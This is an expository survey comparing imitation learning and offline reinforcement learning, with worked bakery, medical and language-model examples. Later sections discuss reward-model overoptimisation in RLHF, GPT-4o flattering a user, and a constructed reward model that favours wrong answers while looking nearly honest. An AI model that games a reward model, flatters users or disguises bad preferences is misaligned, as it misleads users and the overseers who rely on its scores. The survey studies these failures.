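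Brandfonbrener and colleagues' evidence on luck comes mainly from proofs and small examples, because none of their benchmark tasks had random outcomes. Even so, methods that learned action values did best on most of those tasks, especially in a maze where a good route had to combine parts of poor ones. A Decision Transformer did best at turning a pen with a simulated hand with only 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods recovered with 5,000.

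In other experiments, reported in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), simulated people and dogs learned to walk with random noise in their motors, either by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning generally grew with the noise. But both methods could practise in the simulator, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

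### Imitation or values when the data come from experts

When the data comes from experts, copying it seems hard to beat. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) ask when a learned model of value can still do better. Behavioural cloning imitates everything in the data. Offline reinforcement learning learns action values from a fixed dataset, and the version they mainly analyse uses pessimism.

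They consider tasks in which each attempt can earn at most 1 in total, such as those that simply succeed or fail. *S* is the number of situations, *H* the number of steps that effectively count and *N* the number of recorded steps. Their coverage measure *C*\* is stricter than the average defined earlier. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, between how often the best policy meets a pair and how often it occurs in the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two methods fall short of the best policy by at most

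$$\underbrace{\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}}_{\text{imitation}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}}_{\text{offline reinforcement learning}}$$

The first term for imitation comes from the demonstrators' mistakes, which the imitator repeats at each of the *H* steps. This term doesn't contain *N*, so more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it. The second term comes from situations that never appear in the data. For reinforcement learning, both terms shrink as *N* grows, even if the demonstrators were poor, though the first shrinks slowly.

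Take 50 situations, 20 steps and 100,000 recorded steps:

| *C*\* | Limit for imitation | Limit for offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect expert) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 10.01 | 0.16 |

A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, since an attempt can't lose more than 1. Imitation has the better guarantee only if the data match the best policy almost exactly. Actual losses may be lower than these limits, but Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the expert is perfect, no method can guarantee a loss much below *SH*/*N*. All the remaining loss comes from situations that nobody recorded, so neither method has any information about them.

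*C*\* can be above 1 even when the demonstrations come from a faultless expert. If a robot starts from different positions in use than in the demonstrations, the data underrepresent some of the situations it will meet.

### Critical situations

An occasional wrong choice matters less when more of the available actions are good. A robot in a wide corridor can head in many directions and still reach the far end, but at a narrow doorway only one direction works. Kumar and colleagues call the doorway a critical state.

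They define a situation as *non-critical* if it has a large set of good actions, each worth at most ε/*H* less than the best one, and all its other actions are worse by a clear margin. A policy that always chose from the good sets would therefore lose at most ε over *H* steps. All other situations are critical.

Imitation and reinforcement learning do about equally well at the doorway. Reinforcement learning does better in the corridor, because it soon learns from the rewards which directions are clearly bad and can then take any good one, whereas imitation repeats the expert's occasional bad turns as often as they occur in the data. In the proof, the chance that reinforcement learning takes a bad action in a non-critical situation falls exponentially with the number of records there, while the bound for imitation falls only in proportion to 1/*N*. If an attempt includes about one critical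 situation on average, reinforcement learning's worst-case loss is no greater than imitation's unavoidable loss, up to constant factors.

The proof makes generous assumptions. The data must contain every action in every situation several times, the situations must occur as often as they would under the best policy, and the good sets and the margins must be large enough. The proof also covers only one algorithm. The advantage disappears, for example, on a path along a cliff edge, because every step is critical and one mistake ends the attempt.

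A robot arm grasping an object can approach it in many ways, and most mistakes on the way are reversible, so the arm has to be precise only when its fingers close. Treating a patient might have the same helpful structure if most days allow several reasonable choices and only a few decisions are hard to undo.

### Mistakes can make expert data more useful

Kumar and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning on imperfect data with imitation of the same amount of *expert* data. An expert driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of how to return to it, whereas a driver who sometimes drifts provides examples of both the mistake and the recovery, and the rewards distinguish the two.

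This helps only if the data contain enough of every pair of situation and action that the best policy uses more than rarely. Formally, for some threshold *b*, every pair that makes up at least *b*/*H* of the best policy's steps must make up at least *b* of the data. With the right *b*, the limit on reinforcement learning's loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the limit on imitation's loss grows in direct proportion to it. Making a task 100 times as long then multiplies the first limit by about 10 and the second by 100.

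The test used a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and grasp what was inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. For each task, a scripted expert produced 5,000 attempts, with the failures removed. A noisy version of the script, which succeeded with the drawers only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, produced another 5,000, with the failures left in. The figures are percentage success rates.

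| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an object away first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

CQL learned far more from noisy data, collected by a script that often failed, than from data collected by a script that always succeeded. On the last task, it succeeded about six times as often as a policy that copied the expert.

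Tuning also matters, since untuned CQL generally did no better than imitation on expert data. Kumar and colleagues tuned it using only the recorded data, checking for signs that the network was fitting too closely or too loosely. They gave imitation an advantage by reporting its best version from all of training. Someone without the skill to tune a value-based method might still do better with imitation.

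Imitation did better on some tasks. With expert data, it solved the larger of two mazes 4.8 per cent of the time, while tuned CQL never solved it. Imitation also did better at opening a door with a simulated hand, by 86 per cent to 79. In the smaller maze the two were nearly equal, at 53 and 56 per cent, but CQL led by 67 to 55 when the demonstrations began from many different places.

The noisy data for seven Atari video games combined expert play with an equal amount of play from early in a program's training. CQL trained on this mixture beat imitation of pure expert play on five of the games. It scored 158 against 41 on Asterix but lost 89 to 121 on Q\*bert.

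### Imitation that uses the scores

The imitation in these experiments mostly copies all the data it receives, so the results are a stronger case against copying everyone than against copying the best. (In the drawer tasks, removing the expert's failures was already a mild filter.)

Kumar and colleagues consider filtered imitation only in theory. If filtering keeps a tenth of the data, *N* falls to a tenth and the second term of imitation's limit grows tenfold. With data from a perfect expert, filtering therefore only does harm. With mixed data, it can lower *C*\* by removing bad attempts, which may well be worth the loss of data. Kumar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning still has the better guarantee on long tasks, because the limit for filtered imitation still grows in proportion to the number of steps. They didn't test filtered imitation on the noisy drawer attempts, which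 would have shown how much of CQL's gain came just from knowing which attempts had succeeded.

The researchers tested another method that uses the scores. It estimates how well each action turned out when the original players carried on from there, then moves the copied policy towards the better actions once. Full reinforcement learning repeats this, re-estimating the values as the policy improves. The repetition matters when the original players usually went wrong after a good action, because a single round will undervalue that action. On the noisy Atari data, CQL beat the single-round method on five of the seven games, by 87 to 26 on Breakout and 125 to 23 on Seaquest. It lost slightly on Pong and by more on Q\*bert. The single-round method had the advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tuned it by playing the games.

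Using the scores once isn't always enough on long tasks. A bakery that chooses one recipe makes only one decision and has no later ones to correct, so this part of the case for reinforcement learning doesn't apply to it.

### Averaging two good actions

A policy that averages actions can also fail when a situation has several good ones. Suppose one of the bakery's two best loaves uses 2 grams of yeast and proves for 18 hours, and the other uses 20 grams and proves for 2 hours. A network trained to minimise squared error on these two recipes will predict their average, 11 grams for 10 hours, and the dough will collapse. Likewise, if half of all drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that averages their steering will drive into it.

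Picking a single recorded example avoids this, because it copies one complete action. A policy can also avoid it by learning a separate probability for each method and then choosing one. Filtering doesn't solve it, since both loaves are among the best.

Learning values helps only if the data include some of the bad actions between the good ones. If the data include a few collapsed loaves, the model can learn that 11 grams for 10 hours scores badly, and the search will settle on one of the two good methods. Without those loaves, a smooth curve fitted through two high scores may predict an equally high score halfway between them.

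## Size of the action space

A bakery that sells only five loaves has a small action space. Suppose its panel has marked each loaf 20 times, so *K* is 5 and *n* is 100. A model of these records is a table of five averages. With a spread of 1 in true value and noise of 0.5 in each mark, as before, each average is off by about 0.11. The loaf with the highest average is worth about 1.16, almost as much as the bakery would get if it knew all five true values. The loaf with the highest single mark is worth about 1.12.

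The two methods differ more in what they lead the bakery to expect. The highest average overstates the loaf's true value by about 0.01, while the highest single mark overstates it by about 1. A search has little to exploit in the table because the table contains only five predictions, each based on 20 marks. The choice of rule hardly matters here either. Xiao and colleagues point out that pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all find the best action with high probability once people have tried every action often enough.

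### More actions, the same 100 records

Suppose *K* grows while the bakery still has 100 records, one for each of 100 recipes. In the earlier formula, *s* × ρ × *z*(*m*), a wider search raises *z*(*m*) and does not change the other factors. If the model's error is 1 for every recipe, its pick is worth 1.77 when *K* is 100, 2.72 when it is 10,000 and 3.44 when it is 1,000,000, with each hundredfold increase adding less than the one before. The best observed example is worth 2.24 whatever the value of *K*, so the model's pick overtakes it at about 800 recipes.

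These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large in spaces of any size. The last assumption is generous, because 100 records cover a million recipes much more thinly than they cover 100.

Suppose instead that the model's errors are still independent, but are 10 on 1 per cent of recipes and 0.5 on the rest. For most recipes, its prediction is now as accurate as a panel's mark.

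| *K* | Unreliable predictions | Chance that one of them is highest | True value of the pick | Value without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 0.19 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically 100% | 0.25 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Practically 100% | 0.38 | 4.35 |

With 100 recipes, the highest of the 99 reliable predictions is about 2.8. The single unreliable prediction has a spread of about 10, so it exceeds 2.8 roughly four times in ten. With 10,000 recipes, the highest of the 100 unreliable predictions is about 25, and the highest reliable one is only 4.3. On average, just 1/101 of an unreliable prediction reflects true value, so a recipe with a prediction of 25 has an average true value of about 0.25.

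Between 100 and 1,000 recipes, overoptimisation occurs: the predicted score rises while the true value falls sharply. Over that range, a few huge errors among many small ones have the same effect as the heavy-tailed errors described earlier. Beyond 1,000, the true value rises slowly again because the search is choosing only among recipes with unreliable predictions, and those with higher predictions are still very slightly better.

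This model's root mean squared error is 1.12, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish it from the model with an error of 1 everywhere.

### Searching billions of molecules

Both effects occur in drug discovery. Docking programs estimate how well each molecule in a library would fit a protein, and chemists then make and test some of the highest-scoring molecules. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that the best scores improve with the logarithm of the library's size. A larger library is also more likely to contain molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring.

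So far the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and the ones that chemists tested bound more strongly to the protein. None of the hits from the smaller library had a measurable effect on the protein's activity, but the chemists had tested only 34 of its molecules, too few for a firm comparison. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other comparisons that also favour larger libraries.

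This is less reassuring for the bakery than for chemists. Chemists test dozens of top-scoring molecules, so a few wrongly high scores waste only a few tests. The bakery picks one recipe, so one wrongly high score is enough to ruin the result.

### The effective number of options

The number of actions can be misleading, because a model's errors about similar recipes are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 recipes are 100 basic doughs with 100 variations each, and all variations of a dough share 90 per cent of the variance in both true value and model error. The highest prediction is then about what we would expect from 850 independent recipes. With an error of 1, the chosen recipe is worth 2.26 instead of 2.72, hardly more than the best observed example.

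Shared errors can also help. If the model overrates every recipe by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so the bakery makes the same pick as it would without the error. If 90 per cent of the error variance is of this kind and the true values are independent, the pick from 10,000 recipes is worth 3.67.

The collapse in the table also depends on the unreliable recipes being independent. If the 100 unreliable recipes among the 10,000 are all variations of one dough and share one true value and one error, the bakery picks one of them about a third of the time instead of always. The pick is then worth about 2.3 instead of 0.25. So the bakery should ask how many separate ways the model can be badly wrong before worrying about the size of *K*.

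A result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows how far correlation can reduce selection error. Take *m* actions that are all equally good, with estimates whose errors average zero and have a mean square of *c*. However the errors are related, the highest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{m-1}}$$

With 101 actions and *c* = 1, this minimum is only 0.1. It occurs when the model overrates 100 actions by 0.1 each and underrates the last one by 10. Independent normal errors of the same size would give an overestimate of about 2.5.

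In practice the overestimate usually grows with the number of actions, as it did in that paper's experiments on Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program estimates an action's value partly from its own highest estimate for the next step. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports the same growth and proposes a correction, but the best setting for the correction rose from 3 with 20 actions to 6 with 80. A correction tuned on a small action space may therefore need retuning on a large one.

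Written text is the extreme case of a large action space. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each point, there would be about 10³⁰ answers, far more than any dataset could hold. A model of text can work only if what it learns from recorded answers carries over to similar ones, which can't be judged from the number of possible answers.

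### How the guarantees depend on *K*

Researchers have worked out how the number of actions, *K*, matters when a model can't use the results of one action to predict those of another. They study a single situation with *K* separate actions, each with random results, and a fixed record of trials.

Xiao and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method. Number the actions from the least tried to the most tried, and let *nⱼ* be the number of trials of action *j*. In the worst case, any method loses at least a constant times

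$$\max_{j\le K}\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\ln j)}{n_j}}$$

The limit depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, and much more strongly on how often the least-tried actions were tried. Suppose 10,000 trials are spread evenly over the actions. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies the logarithmic part by only about 1.7, but it also cuts the trials per action from 1,000 to 10, which multiplies the limit by a further 10. Once the number of actions *K* is larger than the number of trials *n*, at least one action has never been tried, and we can't rule out from the record that it is the best.

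Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, get a more hopeful result by assuming that the best action is reasonably common in the record. With one situation, the coverage measure *C*\* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data. Leaving out constants, the pessimistic rule loses at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(2nK)}{n}}$$

If *C*\* is at least 2, no method can guarantee a loss much below √(*C*\*/*n*), which doesn't depend on *K*. Suppose the best action makes up a tenth of 1,000 records. The pessimist's limit is 0.33 with 20 actions and 0.49 with 20 million, so making the space a million times larger raises the limit by only about half. But with the 10⁴⁷⁰ answers in the text example, the limit is 3.3, while the largest possible loss is 1. At that size even the logarithm of *K* is too large for the limit to be useful,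 and a useful guarantee has to come from a model that links similar answers.

*K* doesn't appear in Huang and colleagues' lower bound either, but it can still affect the bound through the coverage coefficient. If people tried all *K* actions equally often and only one is best, that coefficient equals *K*.

Picking the action with the highest average can fail even when the data cover the best action well. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case where this happens, for instance with 500 records and 125 million actions.

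1. The best action always pays 0.5 and makes up 91 per cent of the record. Every other action pays 0.525 half the time and otherwise nothing.
2. About 45 records contain other actions, nearly all of them different, and about half of these paid 0.525.
3. One of those lucky actions therefore has the highest average. It also has the highest single label, so picking the best observed example fails in the same way. The chosen action is really worth 0.26.
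4. The pessimist subtracts about 0.17 from the common action's average and about 3.6 from that of any action with one trial, and so chooses correctly.

Ignoring the scores and choosing whatever people did most often also works here. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that if the best action makes up more than half of the data, this rule's expected loss shrinks exponentially as the data grows, whatever *K* is. If the best action makes up two-thirds of the data, the upper bound on expected loss is about 0.003 with 100 records. If its share is below half, the rule can fail completely.

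Large action spaces are even harder to handle when the data consist of comparisons. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) calculate how many pairwise comparisons are enough to identify the best action, assuming a rater who knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the rarest action's share of the data, because a pair appears only when both of its actions are drawn. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the leading term of their formula is about 2,300 comparisons with 10 equally common actions and about 460,000 with 100. Far fewer may be needed in practice, especially if a model can generalise across similar actions.

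### Long plans that nobody has tried

A long plan has a huge number of possible versions even if each step offers only two choices. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows how an optimiser can take advantage of this. It considers evaluating a new policy by reweighting the record. The estimate is a weighted average of patients' results, with each patient weighted in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is than the doctors were to make the same choices. A patient gets zero weight if the new policy would never have made those choices.

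In one of their examples, a first treatment ends in +1 or −1 equally often, for an average of 0. A second ends in +1 half the time. Otherwise it leads to a series of further operations, with two options at each, which always ends in −5. Its true average is −2. (The paper gives −1.5, which doesn't follow from these rewards.)

Suppose a coin toss decided every treatment for 1,000 patients, so that about 250 went through the operations. With five further choices there are 32 possible sequences, and the record almost certainly contains them all. With 20 further choices there are over a million possible sequences, and the record contains only about 250 of them. A policy can then begin with the second treatment and continue with a sequence that isn't in the record. Every −5 gets a weight of zero, so only the good results remain and the estimated value is +1. An optimiser selects this policy over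 the first treatment, whose estimate is correctly close to 0.

Testing the policy on held-out patients doesn't expose the error if the test uses the same kind of estimate, because the unrecorded sequence is probably missing from their records too. Allowing only actions that the doctors had a reasonable chance of choosing doesn't help either, because the coin in this example gave every option a chance of one half.

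Liu and colleagues propose allowing an action for a patient only if the record contains that action for someone in a similar condition. If *x* describes the patient and δ is the largest difference that still counts as similar, the eligible actions are

$$A(x)=\{a:\ \text{the record contains some }(x',a)\text{ with }\operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le\delta\}$$

With a tiny δ, the policy can only repeat what each patient received. As the record grows, the eligible set comes to include everything the doctors might do.

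At any single step, the patients similar to a given one provably keep a total weight of at least 1 − δ*LK*, where δ is the maximum distance between patients who count as similar, *L* measures how sharply the policy may change between them, and *K* is the number of actions. When this bound is positive, the policy can't remove a whole group of similar sick patients from the estimate. With 25 actions and *L* = 1, a δ of 0.02 guarantees a weight of at least 0.5, while a δ of 0.04 guarantees nothing. A larger action space therefore requires a narrower definition of "similar". The protection is weaker over several steps, because the data may contain each choice without containing the whole sequence.

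### Tests of the restriction

Liu and colleagues first used a simulation of brain tumours, in which a policy decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. Over a billion schedules are possible, and the training data covered 1,000 simulated patients. In one version of the task, the data left out facts that affect how the tumour develops. In the table, random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by practising in the simulator scores 100. The overestimate is the predicted score minus the true one.

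| Method | Score, facts missing | Overestimate | Score, full information | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions only | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 |
| Same objective, no restriction | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 30.8 |
| BCQ | 13.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 14.8 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 19.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 | −2.7 |

The restriction improved the result and greatly reduced the overestimate in both versions. But learning values pessimistically did better with full information. The very low scores in the second column are partly due to how the researchers chose the final policy. When they kept the best-looking version from all of training and estimated the prescribing pattern from the data, BCQ's score rose from 13.6 to 92.9, close to the restricted method's 94.2.

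They then used the hospital records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At each of up to 20 steps, a policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Estimated survival was 92 per cent with the restriction and 87 per cent without it, compared with 81 per cent under the doctors' treatment. Nobody treated patients with these policies, and the estimates come from reweighting held-out records, the method whose flaws the paper describes.

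A reweighted estimate is unreliable when only a few patients carry most of the weight. The restricted policy's estimate was based on the equivalent of 437 patients out of 2,995. The researchers had required at least 200 in an earlier check. When they dropped this requirement, pessimistic value learning produced a policy with an estimated survival of 96 per cent, based on the equivalent of 1.3 patients.

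They also varied δ on the sepsis data:

| δ | Estimate on training data | Estimate on test data | Equivalent number of test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.6 | 86.6 | 1,278 |
| 0.6 | 98.4 | 90.1 | 820 |
| 0.8 | 98.9 | 91.5 | 625 |
| 1.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 | 543 |

Loosening the restriction raised the training estimate every time, while the test estimate peaked and then fell. The final fall is small compared with the uncertainty interval, which was about five points wide for the restricted policy in the main test. The number of comparable patients fell steadily, which is clearer evidence that the policy was moving beyond what had been tested.

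On six standard datasets of simulated walking robots, the restriction did not clearly improve results. Robot movements vary continuously and almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers replaced the restriction with a penalty on unfamiliar movements. On one expert dataset, their method scored 32, compared with 55 for CQL and 50 for the recorded behaviour.

### What the restriction costs

If the bakery chooses only from recipes it has already baked, it gets bread worth 2.24 whether or not 1 per cent of its model's predictions are unreliable. If it searches 10,000 recipes, it gets bread worth 0.25 if those predictions are unreliable and 3.44 if they aren't. On these figures, the search has the higher expected value only if the bakery is more than about 62 per cent sure that its model doesn't have this flaw.

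Limiting a policy to actions in the data can hurt its results less when a plan has many steps. If doctors have tried three treatments on similar patients at each of 20 steps, the policy can still choose among about 3.5 billion plans, nearly all of them new. The best may be much better than any plan in the record. But some will combine drugs that are safe separately and dangerous together, and checking that each treatment has been tried at that step won't reveal this.

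The restriction also depends on a good measure of similarity. The sepsis records contain 44 measurements per patient, and hardly any two patients are close on all of them. If the hospital sets δ large enough to find neighbours, it may count a patient with failing kidneys as similar to one with healthy kidneys and allow the first patient a drug that only the second can tolerate. Liu and colleagues suggest learning a better measure of distance. That measure would be another learned model, although its errors would only widen or narrow the list of allowed actions and wouldn't directly raise any action's score.

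## Language models: training on top-rated answers or optimising a reward model

Few requests to a language model exactly repeat an earlier one, so a company needs a policy that can write new answers. Training on top-rated answers and optimising a reward model can both produce such a policy, and companies have used both methods.

In language models, the equivalent of picking the best observed example is filtered imitation. The company fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on the answers that people rated highest, so that it becomes more likely to write similar answers.

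Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a learned model of the objective, called a reward model. Developers fit the reward model to people's ratings, have the language model write new answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the language model in small steps.

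Some methods combine imitation with optimising a reward model. In expert iteration, a company uses best-of-*n* sampling to pick an answer to each request, then fine-tunes the language model on those answers. The fine-tuning is imitation, but the reward model's errors have already affected which answers were picked. If the reward model overrates long answers, the training set will contain too many of them, and the language model will learn to write at length even though people didn't ask for it. When people have rated every answer, only the label gap and imperfect copying can do harm.

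### OpenAI's FeedME models

OpenAI tried reinforcement learning on human preferences in 2019. Its *Fine-tuning GPT-2* reports that the model trained to write summaries became "mostly a smart copying engine". Only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 83.6 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 96.7 per cent in the reference summaries. A year later, OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and optimised a policy against it, as described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to requests of all kinds and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

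OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of the InstructGPT models it sold, by a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Many people had assumed that the InstructGPT models were trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects this mistake, which its author had also made while spending months discussing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour as an effect of RLHF.

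FeedME is filtered imitation in which people gave all the marks, but a reward model may still have influenced it indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the top-marked answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from models without such training. If OpenAI had optimised any of those earlier models against a reward model, FeedME could have copied habits they learned from that optimisation.

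On 28 November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with its FeedME predecessor. Both models classified 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The new model was slightly less accurate when the prompt included four worked examples (87.2 per cent correct against 91.6), but more than 30 per cent more accurate without examples. It was also much better at rhyme, and its summaries were about 65 per cent longer. When asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, while the older model wrote 23.

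This is weak evidence about the two methods. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it wasn't an independent judge, and OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method.

### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and raters chose the better one. The researchers then trained a policy on these choices with each method and measured how often raters preferred each policy's answers to those of text-davinci-003 on 805 test instructions.

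They did this with both paid crowdworkers and simulated raters. The simulation used 13 combinations of language models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with a standard error of just under 2 points.

| Method | Use of the raters' choices | Simulated raters | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
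| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | Returns the answer the reward model rates highest | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | Imitates answers the reward model chose | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Starting model | None | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | Imitates the answer the rater preferred | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The methods that optimised a reward model did best with both simulated and human raters. Imitating the preferred answers did not help in simulation and seems to have made the model worse in the human test. Expert iteration trained the model on best-of-*n* answers but kept only part of their advantage, so imitation fell short even when the examples were good.

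Binary FeedME filters answers much less strictly than the OpenAI method it is named after. It keeps the better of two answers, while OpenAI kept only answers with the top mark. If quality is normally distributed and raters make no mistakes, the better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 is about 3.2 above it. The source of the answers may also have mattered, because the starting model had been trained on demonstrations from the stronger text-davinci-003, whereas Binary FeedME trained it on its own output.

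The reward model may not have been decisive. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without fitting a separate reward model. In simulation it tied with PPO at a win rate of 46.8 per cent. But training on rejected answers doesn't always help. A method that labelled each answer as preferred or rejected, trained on both kinds, and then asked for the preferred kind had a win rate of only 32.4 per cent.

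Longer answers may also explain part of the winning margins. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570, and PPO made answers longer still. Both human and simulated raters tended to prefer longer answers. Because the raters who supplied the training choices and those who judged the results shared this preference, the test can't show whether users benefit from the extra text.

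Dubois and colleagues also found overoptimisation with real human choices: the win rate rose and then fell as they optimised harder. It didn't fall when all the choices came from GPT-4 with a single prompt, which was far more consistent than people were. With those choices, best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human choices. The researchers suspect that inconsistent raters produce a worse reward model. Consistent with this, when humans judged the outputs, PPO trained on GPT-4's choices won 50 per cent of comparisons, while PPO trained on deliberately noisy choices won 43 per cent.

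### How far a reward model can take a policy

Gao and colleagues measured when optimisation starts to do harm, using their gold reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were then trained on 90,000 of these pairs, with the rest kept for testing. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score during the process.

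They expressed the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is the early gain and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-*n* score peaks at α²/(4β) when *d* = α/(2β), and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). That formula can't be right for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

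With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws. If a better reward model halved β, the peak gain would double to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion draws. With a good reward model, someone using best-of-*n* sampling may run out of computing power long before overoptimisation begins.

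Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws.

Larger reward models were safer to optimise. In reinforcement learning, α stayed the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much new data brought a large improvement, but repeating the same data four times brought none.

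A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the reward model any faster, although the experiment covered only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-*n* sampling did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher gold score. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

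The formula also suggests that if a company collects new ratings during optimisation and uses them to retrain the reward model *k* times at equal distances along the way, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*, provided the coefficients stay the same. This is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment.

All these scores are measured relative to the starting policy, so they show when optimising becomes worse than leaving that policy unchanged. The researchers didn't try fine-tuning on the highest-scoring labelled answers, so the scores don't show when optimising becomes worse than that. The gold model's labels also contained no noise, unlike real ratings.

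Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a check that works with real ratings. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and measured its progress with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The method can't detect faults that both halves share. For example, Lambert suggests that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive. He cites the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the chatbot praised a user for claiming to be a god and a prophet. If raters do reward flattery, a model trained to imitate their favourite answers would learn to flatter too.

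### Reward models for mathematics

In mathematics, the true result is easy to check. In one informal experiment, a researcher had small language models write solutions to problems and trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For each new problem, the researcher chose the solution that the classifier rated highest out of *n*. As *n* grew, the share of chosen solutions that were correct often rose and then fell.

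A variant tested a reward model that deliberately favours bad answers but hides this by staying close to an honest, weak one. The researcher scored each solution by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{weak}}(a)-\varepsilon\,R_{\text{strong}}(a)$$

where *R*_weak is the weak classifier's score and *R*_strong comes from a much better judge of mathematics. Suppose a correct solution gets 0.80 from the weak classifier and 0.90 from the strong one, and a wrong solution gets 0.78 and 0.10. With ε = 0.1, the combined scores are 0.63 and 0.69, so the wrong solution wins. Anyone who watches only the weak score sees a drop of 0.02.

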